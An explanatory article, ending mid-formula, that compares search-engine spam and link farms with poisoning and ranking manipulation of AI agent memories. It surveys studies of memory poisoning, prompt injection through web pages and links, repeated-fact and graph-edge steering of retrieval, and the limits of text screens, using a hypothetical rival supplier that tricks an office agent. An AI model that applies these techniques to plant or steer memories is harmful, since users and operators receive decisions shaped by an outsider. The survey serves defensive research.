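# What search-engine spam teaches about ranking manipulation in AI agent memory

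## How search engines and agent memories decide what to show

A search engine indexes far more pages than anyone could read, so for each query it scores the pages that might be useful and lists them in order of score. A high rank brings visitors and often money, so for almost as long as search engines have existed, people have tried to raise their pages' scores without improving the pages. The study of such manipulation has been called adversarial information retrieval since 2000.

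AI agents now face a similar problem. An agent is a program in which a large language model carries out tasks by reading web pages, calling software tools and exchanging messages. Many agents keep a memory, which is a store they write to in one session and read from in later ones. A memory in regular use soon holds more than the model can usefully read at once, so a rule scores the stored items and picks a few. Some of the stored items come from outsiders, and some of those outsiders have an interest in which items the agent reads.

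### Ranking on the web

*Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) describes a page's ranking score as a combination of relevance and importance. Relevance depends on the query and usually measures how similar the page's text is to the words the user typed. Importance is the page's general popularity, regardless of the query, which search engines often infer from the links that point to the page.

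Google still works along these lines. The U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), an exhibit from the antitrust litigation against the company, records an engineer's account of the main ranking components. "Topicality" measures how well a document fits the query, based on the words in it, the links pointing to it and how long users stayed on it after clicking. "Quality" is closer to trustworthiness, is largely static and depends more on the site than on the query. PageRank, Google's original link-based score, feeds into quality. Links therefore affect both components, so the division is less clean than the 2005 description suggests. According to another exhibit released by the U.S. Department of Justice, Google combines over 100 raw signals into a single score that sets a document's rank.

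Ranking often depends on freshness too. Google's guide to its ranking systems describes "query deserves freshness" systems, which favour newer pages where users would expect them. A search for "earthquake" usually brings up advice on preparing for one, but after a recent earthquake it may bring up news.

A page's owner can influence each of these signals. In 2005, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina defined web spam as any deliberate human action meant to give a page more relevance or importance than its true value justifies. Under this definition, rewriting a muddled page so that readers can follow it is not spam, because the page has improved and the higher rank is justified. Repeating the word "toner" forty times is spam, because it does not improve the page. Some people counted every change that a site owner makes solely because search engines exist, while some professional optimizers counted only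 attempts to rank for queries unrelated to the page's topic. One advantage of the 2005 definition for studying agent memory is that a page can count as spam even if every sentence on it is true.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina also divided the techniques into two groups. Boosting techniques act on a page's score through its text or its links. Hiding techniques conceal the boosting from users and the search company's editors without affecting the score. For example, a spammer can print the repeated words in the same colour as the background.

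Spam was already a large problem at the time. A major search engine's second result for "Kaiser pharmacy" was a page from a site that repeated a few lines of definitions across thousands of pages. Researchers drew three samples in 2002 and 2003 and found that between 6.9% and 18% of each was spam. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina used these figures to estimate that spam made up 10–15% of the web's content. The estimate is rough because two of the samples were of pages and the third was of whole sites.

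Google's current spam policy keeps the core of the old definition and adds attempts to manipulate AI-generated answers in search results. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) dates the addition to May 15, 2026, and describes it as a clarification of existing rules. The policy applies only to Google Search, so it doesn't cover an agent's private memory.

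### Writing, retrieving and using a memory

An office might use an AI agent to order its supplies. In an early session, the office manager tells the agent that the office buys toner from a supplier named Alder, and the agent stores this. Months later, a colleague asks for more toner, and the agent finds Alder in its memory and places the order. A rival supplier, Birch, wants that order. Birch has no access to the office's systems, but it can publish web pages that the agent reads when comparing prices, and it can send messages that the agent reads.

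Real companies already behave like Birch. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that its security researchers had reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies. Each prompt tried to make AI assistants remember the company behind it favourably, for example as a trusted source. The companies were all ordinary businesses, in fields including finance, health and legal services. Microsoft counted attempts, and how well they worked varied between assistants and over time.

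Birch's text matters only if it gets through the three steps that Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*: writing, retrieval and utilization. First, the agent must store a record derived from the text. A later query must then retrieve that record. Finally, the model must act on the record, which it may not do if the record looks irrelevant or conflicts with other evidence.

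Writing is less mechanical than the word suggests. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four channels through which agents write to long-term memory:

- A text explicitly instructs the agent to store something, and the agent stores it as given.
- The operator's standing instructions include a policy such as "save relevant information", and the agent judges incoming content against that policy.
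- A session ends or grows too long, and the agent condenses it into a summary.
- The agent turns a task it has completed into a reusable procedure.

Outside text dictates what the agent stores only when it gives an explicit instruction. In the other channels, what gets stored depends on the model's own judgement. Birch's page therefore doesn't need to contain a command. An agent with a policy of saving relevant information may treat a plain sentence about toner suppliers as worth keeping.

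Content can also enter an agent's memory from sources other than web pages and supplier messages. In *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) use "writer" for any party whose writes the memory accepts, including the other speaker in a conversation, another agent that shares the store, and a tool whose results the agent saves.

The memory usually stores a summary or a paraphrase of what the agent read, so the writing step also hinders attackers, though not enough to serve as a defence. Zang and colleagues measured the effect on 100 cases from LongMemEval, a benchmark that hides facts in long chat histories, averaging over four published attacks and four memory systems. Retrieval succeeded 93.1% of the time when they placed the attack texts directly in the store, and 77.9% of the time when the memory's own writing step processed the texts first. Rewording the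 texts to make them easier to retrieve cut the share that survived the writing step from 59.4% to 47.3%.

Researchers measure attack success at different points in the pipeline, so success rates from different papers may not be comparable. Dash and colleagues count an attack as successful once the memory store contains the attacker's content or a paraphrase of it. Zang and colleagues require a change in what the agent finally says or does, so an attack that plants content in the store can still fail by their standard.

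Retrieval is the step that most resembles web search. A selector, the rule that ranks records for the current query, passes only the *k* highest (the top-*k*) to the model, which does not see the rest. In the LongMemEval experiments in *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026), each question came with a memory of roughly 250 records, of which the model read 15. Fei and colleagues ran one of their systems with a *k* of five. A person who doubts the first page of search results can turn to the second, but the model in Karunanidhi's setup had instructions to answer from the retrieved records alone and to abstain if they did not contain the answer.

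An attacker therefore does not always need first place, because moving one record across the cutoff between positions *k* and *k* + 1 can be enough. Reading more records as a defense can make answers less accurate. On questions whose answers draw on several sessions, Karunanidhi found that accuracy fell from 0.742 with 15 records to 0.677 with 30 and 0.613 with 50, because the model counted extra records that looked plausible as part of the answer.

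### Scoring rules for memory

The best-known selector comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), in which Park and colleagues built a simulated town whose inhabitants a language model controlled. Each inhabitant had a growing list of observations, and the selector scored them with a sum:

score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Recency starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor of 0.995 for every hour of game time since the agent last retrieved the record, falling to about 0.89 after a day and 0.43 after a week. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives each record when it is created. Tidying a room received a 2, and asking someone out on a date received an 8. Relevance is the cosine of the angle between the embeddings of the record and the query. The language model produces these embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when two texts have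 similar meanings. The selector then rescales each quantity so that the lowest value in the memory becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Park and colleagues set all three weights α to 1, and the model read as many of the top-ranked records as fitted into its input.

The parallel with web search is close. Relevance depends on the query, importance does not, and recency plays the part of freshness.

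Because the rule adds relevance, importance and recency, a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. Suppose the purchasing agent uses this rule. The Alder record, which answers the question but is months old, scores 1.0 for relevance, 0.2 for importance and 0.1 for recency, a total of 1.3. Yesterday's note about a printer jam scores only 0.5 for relevance, but it scores 0.3 for importance and 0.9 for recency, so its total of 1.7 ranks it above the Alder record.

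Rescaling also means that adding one record can change the order of two others. Suppose a memory's importance ratings run from 1 to 5, and ignore recency. A record with a rating of 5 and a relevance of 0.5 scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and beats a record with a rating of 1 and a relevance of 1.0, which scores 0 + 1.0 = 1.0. If a record with a rating of 10 is then added, the 5 rescales to 4/9, or about 0.44, so the first record's score drops to 0.94 and it falls behind the second, although neither record has changed. This hardly matters in a simulated town, where the aim was believable behaviour, but it matters more in a store that competitors can write to.

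According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme. That may hold for research systems, but it fits poorly with what Fei and colleagues found when they read the code of five widely used graph memories, that is, memories that connect records through the people, places and things they mention. Of the ten selectors they classified, none is a sum of recency, importance and relevance. The main families in use in 2026 are these:

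| Selector | What raises a record's score | Example | Nearest signal in web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector similarity | An embedding close to that of the query | Mem0 | Text relevance |
| Fused ranking | A high place in both a vector ranking and a keyword ranking | Graphiti | Text relevance |
| Graph walk | Many short paths from the things the query names | HippoRAG2 | PageRank |
| Mention count | The number of conversation episodes that mention the fact | Graphiti (optional) | Popularity |
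| Weighted sum with a trust term | Similarity, plus a bonus for arriving through a trusted channel | Aegis | Relevance plus site quality |

Aegis, the open-source memory layer that Karunanidhi tested, scores records with a default weight of 0.60 for similarity and 0.15 for trust. The score also has terms for a record's age, how useful it has proved and information about its origin.

Fei and colleagues checked whether each of their ten selectors let a writer change the ranking of someone else's records merely by adding connections or mentions. Five did, including the graph walk and the mention count. They call the other five closed, among them plain vector similarity, which scores each record on its own content. A writer can still manipulate a closed selector by adding a new record worded to score well on its own.

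### Injection, poisoning and ranking manipulation

People often use these terms as if they meant the same thing, and the toner order shows why they do not.

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that the model reads. Birch's price page, for example, might contain a line telling the agent to order from Birch. Dash and colleagues point out that an injected instruction affects the model only when it is in the model's input. The line on Birch's page therefore has no effect if the agent does not read the page on the day it orders toner.

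Memory poisoning means getting false or harmful content stored so that it affects later sessions, and one successful write is enough. Birch's page might falsely state that Alder has stopped selling toner, which is hard to catch because it contains no instruction. Karunanidhi stored 360 plain false statements in a test memory, such as a claim that a user had 15 Spotify playlists when the true number was 20. Aegis, which screens the text of each record before storing it, refused none of them, though it caught 83% of the indirect prompt injections in a separate test. Karunanidhi argues that a better detector of the same kind would not help, because nothing in the wording separates a false number from a true one, and a screen that already had the right number would not need the memory. The argument is convincing for isolated facts like this one, but a false record that contradicts others in the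 store can at least be compared with them.

Injection and poisoning can occur together. The companies in Microsoft's report put an instruction in a link (injection) to leave a lasting record in the assistant's memory (poisoning).

Ranking manipulation means changing which records reach the top-*k*. A poisoner usually needs it, because a false record does no harm in 200th place. But rankings can also be manipulated without adding false records, and an experiment by Fei and colleagues on Graphiti's mention count shows this most clearly. The mention-count selector takes a pool of facts that match the query and keeps the ten with the most mentions. If a writer submits an exact copy of a stored fact, Graphiti merges the two and adds one to the count. The experimenters had one speaker in a conversation resubmit facts that the other speaker had already stated, typically five of them. The fact that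 answered the question dropped out of the top ten on 83% of the questions, compared with 3% when they resubmitted the same number of facts from outside the pool. The model had answered 66 of the questions correctly before the attack, and it got 70% of those wrong afterwards.

Fei and colleagues measured the 70% rate only on the 162 of 430 questions where ten resubmissions were enough to push the answer out, so it doesn't apply to questions in general. The resubmissions added no new facts to the memory. Every record the model read was true and came from the person it concerned, so checking each record's truth or author would not have flagged any of them.

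Birch could try the same on the office's agent if its memory ranked facts by mentions. The store already holds true facts that match a query about toner, such as the printer's model number, the cartridge size, and the office's delivery hours. A supplier has ordinary reasons to repeat these in its messages. Once ten of them have more mentions than the sentence about Alder, that sentence drops to eleventh place, and when the agent has to reorder toner, it no longer sees where the office buys it.

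## Text relevance: keyword stuffing and memories worded like the question

Site owners who want a higher rank can start with the words on their pages, which they alone control. Early search engines judged relevance largely by counting words, so spammers added more of them. Many agent memories compare meanings instead, so an attacker gains most from a record that resembles the question someone will later ask.

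### Repetition and dumping

The classic measure of how well a page fits a query is TF-IDF, short for "term frequency times inverse document frequency". Term frequency is the share of the page's words that match the query word. Inverse document frequency stands for rarity. In the simple version that Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina use, it is the number of pages in the collection divided by the number that contain the word, though practical versions usually take the logarithm. The page's score adds up the products for all the query words that appear on it:

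TF-IDF(page, query) = Σ TF(word) · IDF(word)

In their example, "apple" appears 6 times on a page of 30 words, which gives a term frequency of 0.2. It also appears on 4 of the collection's 40 pages, which gives a rarity of 10, so the page scores 0.2 × 10 = 2 for the query "apple". If the owner adds ten more copies of the word, it makes up 16 of 40 words and the score doubles to 4. A page containing only "apple" would score the maximum of 10. One spammer can hardly change how rare a word is across the web, so repetition is the main way to raise the score.

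Repeating a word helps a page rank for only one query or a few. A spammer who wants a page to appear for many queries can instead fill it with unrelated words, sometimes an entire dictionary. On a page of 10,000 different words, each word has a term frequency of only 0.0001, so the page ranks below any page that is really about the word searched for. But it still scores above zero for every query that contains one of its words. If only three pages in the collection contain a rare word, the dictionary page will be among the top results for that word, however low its score.

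Spammers also stuffed keywords into titles, because search engines gave titles extra weight. They stuffed the keywords meta tag, a field that describes a page to search engines, so heavily that by 2005 search engines gave it low priority or ignored it. Search engines lost little by doing this, because visitors don't see the tag. A memory system that ranks the same text its model will read can't discount that text in the same way.

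As filters for plain repetition appeared, spammers disguised the repetition. They inserted spam words at random positions in copied news articles, or joined sentences from different sources so that the page might come up in searches for any of the original topics.

### Matching meaning instead of words

A selector that uses embeddings does not count words. It treats each embedding as a vector, which points in some direction, and computes the cosine of the angle between the query's vector *q* and the record's vector *r*:

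similarity(q, r) = (q · r) / (|q| |r|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose a vector had only two numbers, one for toner suppliers and one for everything else. A colleague's question about where the office buys toner would be (1, 0). The office manager mentioned Alder in a longer message about deliveries and invoices, so that record might be (0.6, 0.8), with a similarity of 0.6 to the question. A single sentence from Birch about who supplies the office's toner might be (0.96, 0.28), with a similarity of 0.96. The numbers in a real embedding don't have such clear meanings, but similarity is calculated the same way.

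Cosine similarity divides by the vectors' lengths, so a record's score depends only on how closely its vector's direction matches the question's. Saying the same thing ten times therefore gains little. The modern equivalent of keyword stuffing is to word the record like the expected question and add the desired answer. This also works on memories that combine vector and keyword rankings, such as Graphiti, because a record that reuses the question's words ranks well in both.

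Dumping carries over less well. In the simplified geometry, a record that covers *n* unrelated topics equally has a similarity of 1/√n to each of them, which is 0.5 for four topics and 0.1 for a hundred. An attacker who wants to reach many questions therefore does better with many short records. The rare-word trick still partly works, because a selector that always returns *k* records fills its list with the closest ones, so a weak match can get in when the memory holds little on the subject.

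In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) search for the most effective wording of a planted memory. They start with the memory an attacker wants to plant and a set of questions a user might plausibly ask about its topic. A language model generates rewordings, a second check rejects any that change the meaning, and they keep the one with the highest average similarity to the questions. The attacker needs only a reasonable guess at the questions, much as a search engine optimizer needs a list of target queries, and doesn't need access to the victim's memory.

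Earlier attacks used more complex methods. According to Karunanidhi, PoisonedRAG optimized its false texts and succeeded about 90% of the time with five texts per question, while AgentPoison (2024) tuned trigger phrases so that poisoned records would cluster in embedding space. MINJA (2025) used ordinary queries to get an agent to store false reasoning, without direct access to its memory.

### A memory with 1.2% false records

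Karunanidhi tested how well an attack works without trigger phrases, instructions to the agent or trial runs against the selector. For each of 120 LongMemEval questions, a small language model received the question and its true answer. In a single pass, it invented a plausible false answer and wrote three short exchanges between a user and an assistant that asserted this answer and reused the question's key words. The resulting 360 records made up about 1.2% of the corpus.

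With the product's ranking bonus for trusted sources switched off, accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300, so the memory retained 35% of its utility. A poisoned record ranked first for all 120 questions. Poison made up 20% of what the model read, or three of 15 records, so all three false exchanges reached the top-*k*. The poisoned records ranked high because of their wording. In the example Karunanidhi prints, the user's half of the exchange is essentially the benchmark question, and the poisoned records scored 0.32 higher in cosine similarity than the genuine evidence.

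In a variant with the same questions and the same poison, the selector still retrieved the genuine evidence for about 99% of the questions, yet accuracy was only 0.317. The model usually read the right value alongside the wrong one, which appeared three times, whereas in the mention-count attack on Graphiti the answer itself dropped out of the list. Answers that adopted the false value accounted for only part of the loss.

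Karunanidhi works for Quantify Labs, which develops Aegis, the memory layer under test. This conflict of interest is less worrying because the results reflect poorly on Aegis.

A bigger limitation is that the model that wrote the false records had the exact wording of every question. Karunanidhi considers it realistic for an attacker to know what people are likely to ask an assistant with a known purpose. That is plausible for Birch, since people in any office with a printer will eventually ask about toner, but less so for a question about how many playlists someone has. The experiment also stored the false exchanges word for word. Many memory systems condense their input, and that step lowered retrieval success in the tests by Zang and colleagues. But an attacker who tried several wordings could do better than one who wrote a single draft, so the measured damage isn't an upper limit.

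### How search engines recognized spam by its text

Search companies had considerable success against keyword stuffing with filters that examined the pages themselves. Fetterly, Manasse and Najork, in *Spam, Damn Spam, and Statistics*, proposed in 2004 that machine-generated pages would stand out as statistical outliers. Spirin and Han, in *Survey on Web Spam Detection*, list some of the features they found:

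- Spam sites had unusually long host names, full of dots, dashes and digits. Of the 100 longest, 80 referred to adult sites and 11 to sites about credit.
- Most spam pages on the same host had nearly the same number of words.
- Spam pages changed very quickly, in some cases at every request. The amount of week-to-week change was enough by itself to detect the most volatile spam hosts 97.2% of the time.

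Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006), in *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis*, looked more closely at the text. They drew 17,168 English pages from a Microsoft crawl and judged each by hand, finding that 2,364 of them (13.8%) were spam. They then measured how the share of spam varied with simple features of a page:

| Feature | Spamming practice behind it | Share of spam among such pages |
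|---|---|---|
| Title of 24 words or more | Stuffing keywords into the title | More than half |
| Average word length of 8 letters | Running words together ("freemp3") to catch queries typed without spaces | 50% |
| Average word length of 10 letters | The same | 100% |
| Compression ratio of at least 4 | Repeating the same content | 70% |

The compression ratio is a page's size divided by its size after compression. Compression programs replace repeated passages with short references to the first copy, so repetitive pages have high ratios. The median ratio was 2.1. Ntoulas and colleagues also measured how common each page's three-word sequences were across the collection. Spam was more frequent among pages whose sequences were very common or very rare, probably because repetitive pages reuse common sequences and random strings of words produce rare ones.

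Compression was the best single feature, but a classifier that used it alone found only 27.9% of the spam and misclassified 12.0% of all pages. The best classifier combined the features using ten decision trees, trained in sequence, with more weight given each time to the pages that earlier trees had misclassified. It found 86.2% of the spam and wrongly flagged 199 of the 14,804 legitimate pages (1.3%).

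Spam pages with correct grammar could still be detected. In *Detecting Phrase-Level Duplication on the World Wide Web*, Fetterly, Manasse and Najork (2005) describe a large number of spam pages from a handful of servers in Germany. Software had assembled the pages from well-formed German sentences, so a filter that checked one sentence at a time would have found nothing wrong. The researchers caught such pages by looking for phrases that recurred on many of them.

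### Why a text screen misses a false fact

The screening pipeline in Aegis caught most indirect injections but none of these false records. Its stages check a record's format, look for passwords and other secrets, apply rules for typical injection phrases, and pass records from untrusted channels to a language model for a verdict.

The pipeline detects injections fairly well, though slightly less precisely than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract pairs an 83.2% catch rate for indirect injections with a 1.5% false alarm rate on harmless text that contains suspicious words, but the detailed results show that these figures come from different configurations. Without the language model, the pipeline has the 1.5% false alarm rate but catches 62% of indirect injections. Adding the model raises the catch rate to 83.2% and the false alarm rate to 3.5%.

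All 155 indirect injections that the pipeline caught without the language model set off its detector for secrets, because they contained strings that looked like login credentials. The rules for injection phrases caught none of them. Both the detector and the rules look for recognizable patterns, which a plain false statement doesn't contain.

Karunanidhi argues that a better detector would not help, because a content screen by definition receives only the record's text, and a false record can have exactly the same text as a true one. The false playlist count, for instance, would be true of some other user. The screen has to treat both records the same way, so it will either store the false one or reject the true one.

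So telling the two apart requires information from outside the text. For a private fact, such as a playlist count or an office's usual supplier, the memory itself may be the only other source.

The argument is weaker where general knowledge can reveal the attack, because a language model used as a screen has some of that knowledge. In one test case from Dash and colleagues, a document presents re-entering network credentials at an outside helpdesk address as standard procedure. The document gives the agent no command, but a model can still recognize the procedure as suspicious.

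Their benchmark, MPBench, separates strong-signal attacks, which contain commands or other conspicuous patterns, from weak-signal attacks, which read like ordinary facts or records of past tasks. The best of the four injection defences they tested caught 84.44% of the strong-signal attacks and 42.50% of the weak-signal ones. Retraining another defence on memory poisoning raised its weak-signal detection rate from 18.34% to 46.66%, while its false-alarm rate rose from 0.33% to 5.33%. Screens can catch some attacks that contain no instruction, so Karunanidhi's rate of zero is not universal. But an attacker who is free to choose the statement can pick one that looks ordinary.

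The features that exposed web spam don't help detect a false memory written as one well-worded sentence. Spam filters also had little to go on except the page, and they caught more than four in five spam pages. But the features that Ntoulas and colleagues used detect signs of keyword stuffing and mass production, and none of them measures whether a page is true. The false playlist record has no overloaded title, and its words are of normal length and in an order typical of everyday English. Compression doesn't help either, since very short texts often grow when compressed.

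Web spammers had to mass-produce pages because each one competed with millions of others. In a memory of about 250 records, three exchanges were enough. Ntoulas and colleagues did not expect to catch all spam, but they hoped to make effective spam take more work to produce than genuine content. That is harder to do when so little text is needed, because a single false sentence takes no more work to write than a true one.

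Some attackers may still be detectable because they mass-produce their text. Pulipaka and colleagues designed their attack around a reusable template that fits many documents and many planted memories, so a company that hosts memories for thousands of users could look for the same wording across all of them, much like the search for recurring German phrases. A single office with one copy of Birch's sentence in its store could not do this, because it would have no other copies to compare.

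### When a planted record has no effect

Karunanidhi's false records were in the store from the start, but a real attacker has to get them there first. MPBench tests whether attackers can do this, using 3,240 attack cases. The attacker's text arrives in a web page, an email, a file or a tool result, and Dash and colleagues check whether it ends up in the agent's memory. They then ask a related question in a new session and check whether the stored text influences the response. They ran the benchmark on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, with the same language model.

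OpenClaw stored 8.33% of plain false facts, and 5.93% of the stored ones influenced the later session. HERMES stored 64.50%, and 42.12% of those influenced the later session. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall success rate of about 0.5% for OpenClaw and 27% for HERMES.

Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to design. HERMES saves information more freely and adds its saved memory to the model's input at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the model calls a search tool. An attacker would gain nothing at HERMES's retrieval step by wording a record like the question, because that step doesn't select among records.

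A planted record may have to compete with other records in the store. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested an attack modelled on MINJA against an agent that answers questions about hospital patients. The attack was meant to make the agent look up one patient's data under another patient's number. With an otherwise empty memory, it succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% on the small model Llama-3.1-8B. When the memory already held six legitimate records, two of them about the patient in question, the rates fell to 6.67% and 0%.

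The protection weakened as the agent read more records. On GPT-4o-mini, the attack's success rate rose from 6% with three retrieved records to 20% with five and 38% with ten. On Llama, it rose from 0% to 13.33% and then 27.27%. With ten records retrieved, the selector excluded nothing, because the whole store held only six legitimate records and four malicious ones.

Sunil and colleagues expect real hospital systems, with millions of records, to be much harder to attack, but in Karunanidhi's experiment about 250 legitimate records per question offered little protection. The wording of the records probably explains the difference. The hospital agent ranked records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. The malicious records contained a second patient number and an instruction that the later query lacked, so legitimate queries about the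 same patient matched it more closely. Karunanidhi's malicious records were closer to the question than the genuine evidence was. If this reading is right, the size of the store matters less than whether it holds a legitimate record that fits the question better than the attacker's.

A planted record also depends on someone asking about the right subject. Pulipaka and colleagues study what they call sleeper memory poisoning, in which a document makes an assistant store a fabricated memory about its user that takes effect in a later conversation. They placed such memories among harmless ones and gave six language models new tasks, half of them related to the planted memory and half unrelated. For memories meant to change an agent's actions, retrieval and use both depended heavily on the topic:

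| Later task | Planted memory retrieved | Affected the agent's behaviour once retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Closely related | 94–98% | 60–89% |
| Unrelated | 13–18% | 6–17% |

In these tests a separate language model, rather than a cosine ranking, chose which memories to pass on. A more capable selector therefore does not solve the problem by itself, because it still chooses memories by relevance, and the planted ones are relevant.

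The low figures for unrelated tasks are more reassuring about accidental damage than about targeted attacks. Birch's sentence would seldom affect booking a meeting room, but Birch doesn't need it to, because the sentence would surface when somebody orders toner.

For the attack to succeed, the agent must also store the memory before retrieving it and act on it afterwards. Across all three steps, the attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of related agent tasks, depending on the model. The models differed most in how readily they stored the memory. When they managed their own memories, GPT-5.4 stored 97.0% of the attack memories meant to change an agent's actions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 6.5%.

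The design of the memory also makes a difference. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a benchmark of 155 sequences of sessions in which an agent does office work, plans travel, handles banking or uses Slack. The attacker's text appears once, in a single tool result, and the agent then carries on with ordinary tasks. Some sequences begin with about 48 sessions of earlier conversation, so the planted text has to compete with that history. The researchers tested five memory systems, including Graphiti and Mem0.

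None of the five memory systems resisted poisoning completely, and the effects varied considerably. Yang and colleagues also had a language model revise the attacker's text for each system, using a description of the system and feedback from trial runs. This raised attack success by roughly 2% to 31%, so an attacker can benefit from tailoring text to a particular memory system, as optimizers tailor pages to a particular search engine.

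MemoryDojo also distinguishes planted records that persist from those that propagate. A record persists if the agent keeps retrieving the original entry. It propagates if the agent acts on the entry and then stores new records of what it did, which contain the attacker's content. If the office's agent orders toner from Birch once, it may retrieve its own note about the order the next time someone needs toner.

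## Links: link farms and memories stored as graphs

A page's owner writes its text, but other people decide whether to link to it. Links therefore looked like better evidence of a page's worth than its text, until spammers built pages only to link to other pages. Some agent memories also rank records by their connections. They are easier to manipulate this way than the web was, because a writer can attach connections to other people's records.

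### PageRank and the link farm

PageRank imagines a reader who wanders the web by clicking at random. At each step the walker follows a random link on the current page with probability *c*, typically 0.85, and otherwise jumps to a random page among all *N* pages on the web. A page's score is the share of time the walker spends there:

p(i) = c · Σ p(j) / out(j) + (1 − c) / N

The sum runs over the pages *j* that link to page *i*, and out(j) is the number of links on page *j*. Each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to, so the most valuable link comes from a high-scoring page with few other links. The last term, (1 − c)/N, is the page's share of the random jumps. It is the lowest possible score, because even a page with no incoming links receives it.

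Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina sort pages by how much control a spammer has over them. Inaccessible pages are those the spammer cannot change. Accessible pages belong to others but let the spammer add something, such as a blog comment containing a link. The spammer fully controls their own pages, which together form a link farm. One of these is the target, which the spammer wants to rank highly, and the others support it.

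Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, proved which arrangement gives the target the highest score. All *k* supporting pages link to the target and to nothing else, the target links back to them, and no page in the farm links to the outside. Any links that the spammer has obtained on accessible pages also point to the target. Let λ be the score that these outside links pass on before damping, that is, before multiplication by *c*. The scores of the target and of each supporting page are then

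p(target) = c · (λ + k · p(support)) + (1 − c) / N

p(support) = c · p(target) / k + (1 − c) / N

Putting the second equation into the first gives

p(target) = [cλ + (1 − c)(ck + 1) / N] / (1 − c²)

With *c* = 0.85, 1,000 supporting pages and no outside links, ck + 1 is 851 and 1 − c² is 0.2775. The target therefore scores 851 / 0.2775, or about 3,067 times the minimum.

Without its links back to the supporting pages, the target would score only 851 times the minimum. With those links, a walker that leaves the target returns two steps later unless it jumps away first, which multiplies the score by 3.6. Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008) give a similar figure in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time* for the simplest case, in which a page can often multiply its PageRank by three to four by exchanging links with a single partner and linking to nothing else.

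The formula also shows how much an outside link helps. Suppose a blog page has 100 times the minimum score and contains ten links, one of them in a spammer's comment. That link passes on ten times the minimum score, which helps the target as much as ten supporting pages would. So spammers posted links in guest books and wikis, got their sites into web directories, and bought expired domains that other sites still linked to. Some also built "honey pots", useful pages such as copies of Unix documentation, which attracted honest links and passed the score on through hidden links.

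Spammers could gain more by cooperating. If two farms each have 1,000 supporting pages, and their target pages link to each other instead of back to the supporting pages, each target's score rises from 3,067 to about 5,673 times the minimum. The two farms' total score stays the same, but less of it goes to the supporting pages, which spammers don't need people to find.

Without outside links, all of a farm's score ultimately comes from random jumps to its own pages. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina used this to detect farms. They calculated PageRank a second time, allowing jumps only to pages known not to be spam, and looked for pages that lost most of their score. In AltaVista's index from August 2003, the method flagged 25,000 of 31 million sites, and about 95% of the flagged sites were the targets of very large farms. Other methods flagged unnaturally regular link patterns, which a spammer could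 disguise by accepting a lower score.

Search companies could also change where the random jumps lead. In *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense*, Farach-Colton, Farach-Colton and colleagues (2018) model ranking as a game in which the spammer can create new pages for free. Each new page receives its share of the random jumps, so the original PageRank has no resistance to spam in this model. To their knowledge, Google has never used the original PageRank for web search, partly for this reason.

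In Personalized PageRank, every jump returns the walker to a chosen starting point. If that point is a trusted page, a spammer who adds a thousand new pages gets no jumps to any of them. The spammer can still keep the walker inside the farm until the next jump once it arrives, but can make it arrive more often only by taking over pages the walker already visits.

### Finding records by walking through a graph

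Some agent memories also use Personalized PageRank, but they choose its starting points for relevance rather than trust. *HippoRAG* (2024) starts the walk at the people, places and things named in the question. *From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025) describes HippoRAG's successor, HippoRAG2.

HippoRAG2 first turns its stored passages into a graph. A language model extracts facts from each passage as triples, such as (office, buys toner from, Alder). The subject and object of each triple become nodes with an edge between them. The system also connects names whose embeddings are very similar, since these are probably synonyms. Each passage becomes a node too, with an edge to every name extracted from it.

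When a question arrives, the system finds the triples whose embeddings are closest to it, and a language model discards the irrelevant ones. The names in the remaining triples become the main starting points, or seeds, for the walk. Every passage is also a seed, weighted by its similarity to the question. The walk then scores each passage, and the agent reads the highest-scoring ones. If the language model discards all the triples, the system ranks the passages by similarity alone.

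The walk helps when an answer is spread over several records. Suppose one record lists Alder as the office's toner supplier, and another lists Tuesday as Alder's delivery day. A colleague asks which day the toner will come. The delivery record does not mention toner, so a similarity ranking may miss it, but a walk that starts at "toner" reaches "Alder" and then the delivery record. On questions that require such connections, HippoRAG2 beat standard retrieval by an average of 7 points.

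### Changing the selection with a few edges

The same connections let one writer decide which of another person's records the agent reads. Fei and colleagues call this selection steering. In their example, an agent has to transfer money to the older of two authors. An attacker has compromised another agent that shares the memory, and this second agent adds six edges to the graph. The new edges move an unrelated but genuine passage to the top of the selection, and the first agent pays the wrong author. As in the mention-count attack, checking who wrote each record does not reveal the attack, because the edges are not part of any record.

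Birch could benefit from the same effect. Suppose a colleague stored a true note that the branch office buys its toner from Birch. If Birch's messages mention toner and the branch office together often enough, the walk from "toner" may reach that note before the record about Alder.

How much score a new edge can move depends on the seed's existing edges. The walk jumps back to the seeds with probability α at each step, so α corresponds to 1 − c on the web. Fei and colleagues ran HippoRAG2 with α = 0.5. A seed's strength, str(s), is the total weight of its edges. A new edge of weight *W* takes a share W / (W + str(s)) of the score that leaves the seed. If a writer connects the seeds directly to one record, that record gains approximately

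κ = (1 − α) · Σ π(s) · W / (W + str(s))

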